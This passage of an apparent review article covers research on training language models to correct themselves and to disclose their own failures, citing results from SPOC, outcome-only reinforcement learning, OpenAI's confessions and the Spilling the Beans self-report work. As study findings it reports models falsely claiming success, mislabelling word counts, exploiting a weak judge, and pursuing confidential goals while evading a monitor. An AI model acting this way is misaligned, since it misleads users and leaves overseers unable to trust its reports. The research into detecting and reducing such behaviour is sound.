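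Ordinary models don't write in this form, so training starts with examples. The researchers sampled several answers per question from the model itself and kept the questions that had both right and wrong ones. They showed the model a right answer beside another answer and had it explain any error in at most two sentences. From these they built two kinds of example:

- a wrong answer, a reflection that rejects it, and a right answer
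- a right answer and a reflection that accepts it.

They gave both kinds about equal weight and masked the tokens of the wrong answers.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, each answer and each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it is correct. The default algorithm, RAFT, samples several responses to a question and fine-tunes the model on the best one. An alternative based on RLOO learns from all the responses by comparing each answer or verdict with the others at the same point in the sequence.

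On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.2% to 61.0%, Llama 3.1 70B from 65.8% to 77.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 75.6% to 77.8%. RAFT without any checks reached 55.2%, 74.2% and 76.6%, so alternating answers and checks added about three points for Llama 3.1 70B and one point for Llama 3.3 70B. The 8B model reached 59.8% when only right answers earned a reward, so rewarding the verdicts too added a modest 1.2 points.

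The gains also came mostly from better first answers. The next table shows how the trained models treated their first answers and what a second answer added.

| Model | First answer right | After the second answer | Right first answers rejected | Wrong first answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 61.0% | 29 of 295 | 135 of 205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.0% | 77.4% | 0 of 385 | 15 of 115 |
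| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 4 of 389 | 24 of 111 |

The 8B model rejected 66% of its wrong answers, and 82% of its rejections were justified. Llama 3.1 70B never rejected a right answer, but it approved 100 of its 115 wrong ones. This may be because a model gains less reward from learning to reject its wrong answers when it makes fewer of them. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were right 77% of the time, so it could have earned 77% of the reward for verdicts by always writing "Yes". Its verdicts were right 80% of the time.

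The largest reported gains came with the RLOO variant, which raised the score of an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 62.6% to 87.2%. But Zhao and colleagues ran the model with Llama's standard chat format. In the format designed for the distilled model, it scored 88.9% without this training, so most of the gain only recovered what the model had lost from the change of format.

SPOC does make the model announce its mistakes. In one published example, Llama 3.1 70B has to find a, given that the positive integers a < b < 2009 form a geometric sequence (each term is the previous one times a fixed whole number r). It claims that 2009 is prime, repeats this through a dozen steps and answers 1. In its reflection it rejects that answer, and in its second attempt it factors 2009 as 7² × 41 and correctly answers 41. But the reflection misidentifies the error. The model blames its correct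 assumption that r² must divide 2009 and doesn't mention its false claim that 2009 is prime.

The word "spontaneous" in the title needs qualifying, because the opening prompt in that example tells the model to reflect on each attempt and to try again if the verdict is "No". The model checks its work without any further request, but the user asked for those checks in advance. The results don't show whether a model trained this way would still check itself if the prompt contained only the problem.

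### Correction as a by-product

Models can also start checking themselves when training rewards only the final result. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case. According to *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025), its training showed that GRPO, a fairly simple algorithm, could lead a model to search through alternatives within one answer. Some researchers called the moments of apparent self-checking "aha moments". But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) cites later analyses that classed most of them as "fake verification", in which the model seems to check its reasoning but the check hardly affects the answer.

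Whether this habit develops seems to depend on the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same outcome-only reinforcement learning. Both began with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Its final score was about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result (verification), abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before the training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues explain the difference by noting that reinforcement learning strengthens what appears in successful attempts,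 so it can't strengthen a habit that the model never shows.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the solutions to display particular habits.

- With solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.
- With empty reasoning, or with meaningless placeholder text of the same length, it stayed at about 30–35%. Room to write more was therefore not enough.
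- With solutions that showed the habits but all reached wrong answers, it did as well as with correct ones.

During the reinforcement learning that followed, Llama kept and strengthened verification and backtracking. If the examples had shown all four habits together, the other two faded.

The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, rewritten as questions with worked reasoning. Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen after training on documents selected because they showed the habits. A control set of documents with few signs of the habits gave little improvement. Backtracking and verification were rare in ordinary mathematical text, which fits the idea that models seldom correct themselves because their training text contains little self-correction.

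This is good evidence that the habits help a small model with Countdown, where a player has to try many combinations, but weaker evidence that models need them in general. Kou and colleagues found that some models improved greatly at mathematics under reinforcement learning but almost never wrote "wait". These models may check themselves in other words, or they may make fewer mistakes.

Outcome-only training can also make a model stop explaining its checks. Partway through training, Qwen wrote things like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed combinations until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. The reward was the same either way, but the shorter form gave the reader less information about what had gone wrong.

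### Rewarding only the judgement

Chen and colleagues rewarded three Qwen2.5 models only for correctly judging their own answers and not, as is usual, for solving problems. At each step, a model answered each mathematics problem in a batch eight times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers dropped problems on which every attempt had failed and built a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then judged these answers and earned a reward for each correct verdict. Because the set was balanced, a model that approved every answer would have been right only half the time. This removes the easy reward that strong models can get under SPOC.

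The table compares this with ordinary training for right answers. Accuracy and length are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy: trained to solve | Accuracy: trained to judge | Tokens per answer: trained to solve | Tokens per answer: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

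Training the models to judge solutions improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems. Training to solve improved judging less reliably. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve changed accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The two kinds of training had almost the same effect on the largest model (7B), so the gap between them may shrink as models grow. Training to judge may improve solving because a model can judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results.

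The models trained to judge also recovered better from errors in unfinished solutions. GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from them. The model trained to judge succeeded much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve barely improved. The models weren't asked to check the partial solutions, so the training seems to carry over to unprompted correction. But Chen and colleagues counted correct final answers, which doesn't show whether the model openly rejected the faulty step or quietly worked around it.

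Alternating between the two kinds of training gave averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. These are about 1 to 2.5 points higher than the averages from training only to solve, but alternating takes extra computation. For the 3B model, training only to judge did just as well, at 29.5%. All the models are small, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds for larger ones.

### The price of correcting too much

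Reconsidering pays only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Let r be the share of wrong answers that a second attempt repairs and e the share of right answers that it spoils. A second attempt then raises accuracy only if first-attempt accuracy is below

r ÷ (e + r).

The same expression gives the long-run share of right answers when both rates stay constant. The table applies it to SCoRe and SPOC, using rates calculated from their results on the 500 competition problems.

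| Model | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (e) | Break-even accuracy | Actual first-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, untrained | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SPOC | 8.8% | 2.7% | 76% | 59.0% |

The untrained Gemini would have needed to be wrong more than three quarters of the time for a second attempt to help. After training, both models had room to gain. But the share of right answers a model can spoil and still improve overall shrinks quickly as its accuracy rises. A model that is right 95% of the time and repairs 14.5% of its wrong answers must spoil fewer than 0.8% of its right ones to improve. Its remaining mistakes are probably also harder to repair, which would lower r.

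Rounds of self-correction after the first add less. After SPOC training, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes produced as many as six successive answers. The second answer corrected 18 wrong answers and made 8 right ones wrong, while all later rounds together corrected 2 and made 2 wrong. Kang and colleagues saw similarly small gains from reflection in reasoning traces.

Checking can lower a model's score even when the model doesn't rewrite anything. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B produce many answers to each problem and choose among them, either by majority vote alone or by a vote that also counted its own verdicts on the answers. Before any training, counting the verdicts lowered its score on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, from 14.3% to 10.7%. After training to solve, it still lowered the Minerva score by 2.2 points. After training to judge, it didn't lower the score on any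 of the four benchmarks, and it added 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench.

Long output is the most visible drawback, but it isn't always wasted. The 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to fewer fake checks. It was almost as accurate on average, but it scored 11.7% against 18.1% on AIME25, a set of hard competition problems. Some of the solving model's extra output evidently helped with the hardest problems. The models in *Physics of Language Models* largely avoided long output. They learned to go back immediately after a false start and still produced solutions without unnecessary steps.

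The next table compares the methods by what training shows or rewards, and by whether the resulting correction is unprompted and announced.

| Method | Study | What training shows or rewards | Unprompted? | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False starts in pretraining text | *Physics of Language Models* | Text in which a correct step follows each false start | Yes | By a marker, without explanation |
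| SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | Right answers on both attempts, with a bonus for repair | No, an instruction precedes the second attempt | Not required, and absent from the published examples |
| SPOC | Zhao and colleagues | Right answers and right verdicts | Partly, since the opening prompt asks for checks | Yes, by a verdict and a short reason |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | Gandhi and colleagues | Right final results | Yes, if the starting model already has the habit | At first, but less as training goes on |
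| Training to judge | Chen and colleagues | Right verdicts on the model's own answers | Verdicts on request, recovery from planted errors without one | Not measured |

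## Training a model to report its mistakes

Methods that teach a model to correct itself mostly reward a correct final answer. When the model can't find one, it serves the reader best by admitting that it failed, but a reward for correct answers gives it no credit for doing so.

### The score for an admission

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar argument about admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who train models to score well on such tests also train them to guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks in the paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below a fair answer that contains false claims. A later version appeared in *Nature*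 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the 10% guess now scores −2.6 on average. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which would fit a target of two thirds.)

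The paper is about whether a model should answer at all. The table below extends its two scoring rules to a model that has already reached a wrong answer.

| Response | Right-or-wrong grading | Confidence target of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no comment | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong answer with a false claim to have checked it | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong answer with an admission that it is wrong | 0 | 0 if the grader treats the answer as withdrawn, otherwise −3 |

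Right-or-wrong grading gives every wrong answer the same score, so adding an admission to one doesn't change the model's score. Replacing an answer with an admission gives up any chance of the answer being marked correct. The confidence target rewards admissions only if the grader lets a model withdraw an answer.

### The same training, repeated 20 times

Feng and colleagues used Countdown puzzles to test what happens to a model that already admits its failures when the reward ignores admissions. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make each report, they gave the model a puzzle with an unreachable target, stopped its search after at least eight attempts, kept a near miss and added a short ending that admitted the failure.

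They ran the same outcome-only reinforcement learning 20 times from this starting model, for 300 steps each. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the random choice of tokens. They then had each of the 20 models attempt 20 puzzles 24 times each and searched the failed attempts for phrases such as "unable to find". The models succeeded in 34% to 49% of their attempts and disclosed 26% to 90% of their failures.

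Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in other settings:

| Model and task | Runs | Attempts or problems solved | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, with an instruction to report failures | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |
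| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, with PPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) | 8 | 23–26% | 67–81% |

The contrast is clearest in the first three rows. Puzzle-solving ability also varied a lot between runs at 7B and 32B, and the spread in disclosure was much smaller with PPO.

In the main experiment, disclosure varied more across runs than solving did, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 4.7 percentage points. The starting model had failed all 20 test puzzles and admitted failing them, which might have exaggerated the spread. But on 80 puzzles chosen without regard to this, disclosure still ranged from 12% to 88%. On the full set of 100, the runs differed in puzzle-solving by no more than chance would produce. Solving and disclosure were almost uncorrelated (about −0.03), so a developer who kept the run with the best puzzle score would in effect be picking its disclosure rate at random.

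The average rate fell slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after it, and half the runs ended with a higher rate than the starting model. The 300 steps of training therefore didn't consistently teach the models to hide failures.

When a model didn't disclose a failure, it either ended without comment or claimed success. In one response, the model wrote "18 - 5 = 13, 13 - 3 = 10. Yes!" and then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15. Models made such false claims in 9% to 28% of failed attempts in the 1.5B runs and 2% to 59% in the 7B runs.

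Some of the spread comes from how models word their admissions, because the main detector looks for a fixed list of phrases. A person who read 97 responses agreed with that detector on 80. Using the broadest detector cut the standard deviation from 18.5 points to 11.3. In one longer run, a different model changed how it phrased its admissions, so the phrase list found them in only 6.7% of failures, while broader detectors found them in 88% to 91%.

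### How small differences grow

Changing the seed changes many things at once, so Feng and colleagues also kept the seed fixed and varied only how the hardware grouped its calculations. Each training step uses 32 attempts, which the hardware can process together or in smaller groups before adding up the results. They tried six ways of dividing the 32. The grouping affects only the rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

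| Attempts processed together | Solved | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 83.6% |
| 8 | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| 16 | 36.5% | 84.8% |
| 32 | 32.7% | 64.4% |

The rates follow no clear order, as expected if the rounding acts like a small random change. Feng and colleagues repeated a run five times with the same division on the same type of hardware, and every repeat matched the original exactly.

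Runs can also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in the model's later attempts. The ten continuations ended with disclosure rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical test had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

A plausible mechanism is that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own output, so a small change in what it writes alters the next update, which alters what it writes after that. The reward counteracts changes that make the model worse at Countdown, but nothing counteracts changes in how often it admits failure. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of disclosure grew from 6 points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300, while the average stayed between 63% and 71%. A run's rank at step 150 poorly predicted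 its rank at step 300.

If this is right, any habit that doesn't affect the reward should be unstable. Feng and colleagues put the sentence "Thanks for the question." into half of the fine-tuning examples, with no rule for when it appeared. After reinforcement learning, the 20 models used it in anywhere from 0% to 90% of their responses. In another version, every prompt ended in "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the sentence appeared only after A. All 20 models followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 did at step 300. The sentence didn't affect the reward in either version, so the clear cue in the prompt kept its use stable. A failed attempt gives no such cue, because the model has to work out for itself that it failed.

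Another explanation is that the reward discourages admissions indirectly. In GRPO, every token in an attempt shares the attempt's score, so when some attempts at a puzzle succeed and others fail, training makes every token of the failed ones less likely, including an honest admission. Feng and colleagues found that this effect worked against reporting in all 517 groups they examined. Words that announce success have an advantage because they also appear in successful attempts, where training makes them more likely.

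But the indirect blame doesn't seem to explain the spread. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from blame raised disclosure by 19 points on average, but three larger experiments with 15 to 20 pairs each found no reliable change. Removing the blame from failed attempts altogether lowered puzzle-solving by about 6 points and didn't make the runs more alike.

### Where a disclosure breaks down

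To disclose a failure, a model has to check its answer, start a report and finish it. Feng and colleagues looked for the step at which the Countdown models stopped. In the fine-tuning examples, the report began as a new paragraph after the last attempted solution. The trained models nearly always finished their attempts, so most had an opportunity to report, but they differed in what they did next.

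The researchers cut off failed responses right after the last attempt and had the models continue. The table gives the average admission rate in the main set of runs.

| Continuation | Failures admitted |
|---|---|
| Original response | 71.0% |
| Restarted with nothing added | 76.1% |
| Restarted after a paragraph break | 83.0% |

The paragraph break also cut the standard deviation between runs from 15.6 points to 6.9. Adding a message that the previous attempt was wrong had no reliable further effect, so a model that has just learned for certain that it failed may still not report it. Adding the first two words of the report raised admission by another 14 points, averaged over several versions of the training.

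That cue depends on the format. In the 7B models, the report continues on the same line. Two of these models with low disclosure rates acknowledged failure in 97% and 100% of cases once the researchers had supplied enough of the report's opening, though by then the researchers had written much of the admission. In a grid puzzle, the problem arose earlier, because models seldom checked their grids until the training included examples of checking. These tests show that runs with low disclosure could still produce the report, but not whether a silent model had detected its failure.

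### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

If nothing in the reward holds the habit of disclosure in place, a penalty for moving away from the starting model might. Feng and colleagues kept a frozen copy of that model. For each token in a response, they compared its probability under the frozen copy with its probability under the model in training:

r = ln(probability in the frozen copy ÷ probability now)

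penalty = eʳ − r − 1.

The penalty is zero if the token's probability hasn't changed, about 0.31 if it has halved and about 0.19 if it has doubled. The training objective included the sum of these values multiplied by a small constant. The penalty applied only to failed attempts in the right format, so the model remained free to change how it wrote successful ones.

| Countdown model | Pairs of runs | Standard deviation of disclosure: no penalty | With penalty | Average disclosure: no penalty | With penalty | Change in share solved |
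|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | 63% | 68% | −6.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | 32% | 80% | +6.9 points |

(The 18.9 comes from a second measurement of the same runs that earlier gave 18.5.) In the shortest-path task, the penalty cut the spread to 30% of its former size and lowered the share of solved problems by about 8 percentage points.

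At 1.5B, the penalty made the runs more alike but didn't clearly make the model more likely to admit failure. The share of failures with a false claim of success stayed at 18%. At 7B, that share fell from 27% to 14%, and the share that ended without comment fell from 21% to 2%. The 7B model also solved more problems, but this gain comes from one model on one task, with a 97.5% interval from 1 to 13 points, so it doesn't establish that larger models can be trained with the penalty without solving fewer problems.

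At 1.5B, the spread in disclosure rates across runs narrowed partly because the penalty slowed learning. Runs without the penalty had reached a similar level of puzzle-solving at step 150, when their disclosure rates had a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Slower learning could therefore account for about half of the drop in standard deviation from 18.9 to 8.9 points.

Feng and colleagues found that applying the penalty only to the failed reasoning before the report worked about as well as applying it to the whole response, and reduced accuracy about as much. Applying it only to the 16 tokens around the start of the report, or only to the text after the last attempt, produced no reliable narrowing. This suggests the penalty doesn't work mainly by protecting the words of the report, but these regions hold under 5% of the tokens, so the penalty may have been too weak there. The failed reasoning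 is also the text that has to change for the model to get better at the puzzle, which may be why stability and skill traded off.

Drift penalties may also make a model's reasoning traces less faithful, meaning that the traces don't reflect what led to the answer. According to Feng and colleagues, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported this effect in a preliminary investigation posted in June 2026, in coding tasks where a model can cheat the tests. One possible reason is that the penalty keeps the wording of the trace close to the original while the reward changes what the model does. The same could happen to failure reports, since a model can keep the phrase but stop using it when it fails. Feng and colleagues saw this happen in a test that used a neutral sentence in place of an admission.

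The evidence for both the instability and the remedy comes from artificial tasks and mostly from very small models. Other model families didn't clearly show the effect in tests with three runs each: Microsoft's Phi-4 disclosed failures at a consistently high rate, a distilled version of Qwen varied little, and Google's Gemma-2-2B didn't reproduce the wide spread. Three runs can easily miss a spread that 20 would reveal, so these tests don't settle whether the effect extends to other families.

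The results also depend on stopping at 300 steps. Three of the 1.5B models that continued training to step 600 ended with disclosure rates of 4%, 0% and 0% by the phrase list, and 10% to 22% by the broadest detector. Outcome-only training may therefore reduce disclosure if it continues for long enough, though rates for five 7B models ranged from 0% to 92% at step 600.

### Confessions

Developers could reward a model for admitting its mistakes. In experiments on programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that such a reward can make a model report failures more often if it still reports some, but can't restore reporting once it has stopped. Gandhi and colleagues found the same limit with backtracking. The reward also must not encourage the model to fail or to confess to mistakes it didn't make.

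OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its mistakes. After the model answers, another message tells it to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke a rule or rewarded for falsely claiming that it did.

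OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count in brackets after each sentence, but it labelled the first three 12, 18 and 12 when they had 11, 19 and 20 words. In its reasoning trace, the model had noted that the counts would be hard to guarantee. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

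On average across the tests, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then not confessing. The share of its violations that it didn't confess may be higher. If the 4.4% is a share of all responses, the model failed to confess 22% of its violations if it broke instructions in 20% of responses, or 5.5% if it broke them in 80%.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that exploited the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their real accuracy fell. Its confessions became more honest over the same training, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is easier to write than an invented one that will convince a judge.

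Nearly all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is the main limitation for ordinary mistakes, though OpenAI presents it as reassuring because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In the letter example, the trace showed that the model had doubts about its word counts. But when a model believes a wrong answer, as Yang and Jia's models seemed to, an honest confession will repeat the error. The results also come from OpenAI itself, which calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

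### Practice at admitting factual errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the user asks a question, the model answers correctly or incorrectly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both of the model's turns, so it learned to give some wrong answers and then admit them.

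The researchers tested whether this honesty carried over to a much harder case. The model worked on tasks that took 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a particular goal and keep it confidential. In one task, it had to organise a visit for conference guests while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it made a false admission in at most 1% of the cases without a secret goal, for an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. When asked what the goal was, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The fine-tuned model still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before and evaded a monitoring program as often.

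The researchers' questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. Li and colleagues observed that the model then tended to stand by its earlier honest reply and add to it. Without the multiple-choice question, it more often denied having a goal or refused to answer. The tendency to stay consistent that makes a model defend a false claim can apparently also make it stand by an admission.

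Li and colleagues then varied the training data to find out why the honesty transferred. When they trained only the admission, with the wrong answer planted, the model revealed no details of its secret goals on any task, and detection fell sharply on two tasks. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers more like the model's own behaviour, restored some of the effect. Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had found a similar gap between planted errors and a model's own errors when they trained models to correct mistakes.

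Another variation used very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to say, correctly, that these answers were false removed most of the transfer, while training it to call them true brought much of it back. The training therefore mainly transfers a habit of reporting what the model believes. This helps expose a secret goal, because the model can read the goal in its instructions. It doesn't help with a sincere mistake, and training the model to call the answers true, which matched its beliefs, taught it to vouch for wrong answers.

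Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, when a user's instruction conflicted with it. The model followed the system prompt in 61% of these conflicts, down from 72%. Since the order to hide the goal was also in the system prompt, some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. On difficult benchmarks, the model did as well as before when told to reason step by step.

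### Admission on request and without one

Confessions and self-report fine-tuning both get a model to admit mistakes when asked. In OpenAI's example, the answer meant for the user still contained the false word counts. Li and colleagues say their training changes only what the model reports when questioned.

Asking a model to report its failures can greatly increase how often it admits them. Feng and colleagues gave Countdown puzzles to Qwen2.5-32B before any reinforcement learning, and it admitted 64% of its failures when instructed to report them and none without the instruction. In all three methods the admission depends on someone asking, but this instruction came before the model had made any mistake, whereas the other two methods ask about an existing answer.

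A separate test would be needed to show whether training a model to confess also makes it admit mistakes unprompted. Researchers could give the model puzzles with no mention of checking, before and after the training, and count how often its answers disclose a failure. They would also need to count admissions after right answers, because a model can learn to apologise too much. A more direct method is to include failure reports in ordinary fine-tuning data. In Feng and colleagues' work, 135 such reports were enough for a small model to disclose about two thirds of its failures unasked, on the one kind of puzzle it had practised, but the habit was hard to keep through the training that followed.

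Alternatively, a developer could have software ask for a confession after every answer and show it to the user. This would take extra computation and would still miss mistakes that the model didn't notice.

### Approval as a reward

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers reward answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. A wrong answer that convinces the rater can score as high as a right one, while admitting the mistake can lower the score by revealing it to the rater.

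*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argued that training a model on human approval can teach it to mislead people in practice and make its wrong answers more persuasive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned the validity of this evidence in a 2026 critique. According to Feng and colleagues, the concern is how the original study set up its reward model. If that setup was faulty, the results may reflect a poor stand-in for human raters rather than human approval itself. The claim is plausible but unsettled.

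Some independent evidence shows that a judge who misses errors can reward them. In OpenAI's test with a weak judge, the model learned to write answers that looked more accurate to the judge while becoming less accurate. The judge was another model, chosen because it was easy to exploit, so the test doesn't show how often human raters reward errors they miss.

### Retracted claims that training reinforces

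Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to repeat a mistake, even one it withdrew. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that answer factual questions after a long reasoning trace. Suppose a model asked to name the highest mountain writes in its trace that Mount Everest is in Arizona, withdraws the claim, and gives the right final answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training makes the whole response more likely, including the claim about Arizona.

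They trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families on two sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and QuALITY asks about particular stories and articles, which the models first studied in additional training. From responses with right final answers, GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question in which the false statement was one of four options. Atmakuru and Goyal then measured

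memorisation = average rate of choosing the false statement after the update − rate just before it.

For comparison, they collected false statements from the models' responses to questions that weren't part of the training.

| Question set | Statements from rewarded responses | Statements from questions outside training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 points | +0.47 points |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 points | −0.13 points |

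On average, models became 4.83 points more likely to choose a false statement from a rewarded response, compared with 0.17 points for one from outside training. A second measure, the probability of the false statement given the question, also rose sharply after the update. The models retained what they had learned through another round of training.

On TriviaQA, where the traces often contained retractions, withdrawing a claim made almost no difference, with withdrawn and unwithdrawn statements scoring within 0.18 points of each other in every model. A retraction in the trace can protect the current answer, but the training update may still reinforce the withdrawn claim.

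The effect was generally stronger on harder questions, which the usual scoring formula can explain. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. If one is right, its score is (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about 2.6. If seven are right, each scores (1 − 0.875) ÷ 0.33, or about 0.4. A false statement in the one successful attempt at a hard question therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement as one in a successful attempt at an easy question. The model is also likely to know less about the subject of a hard question, so its trace may contain more false statements.

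Reinforcement also made the models less likely to abstain. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options and was the correct answer, they chose it 7.23 points less often after the update.

These are changes of a few points on a multiple-choice test, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The model never practised the questions behind the statements from outside training, so some of the gap could come from practice. False statements from unsuccessful attempts at the same questions would make a closer comparison.

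A drift penalty helped little here, lowering the average memorisation score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points from 5.66. The penalty's weight was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but the set-ups differ too much to compare the weights directly.

Penalising every false statement in a trace would be a more direct remedy, but Atmakuru and Goyal point out that it might also discourage the model from trying out ideas and rejecting them. Another possibility is to leave the withdrawn statements out of the update but keep the retractions, much as Zhao and colleagues masked the wrong answers in their training examples for SPOC. This would require a reliable way to find the withdrawn statements, and there could be many of them, since between 25% and 55% of the sentences in these models' traces contained a false claim.
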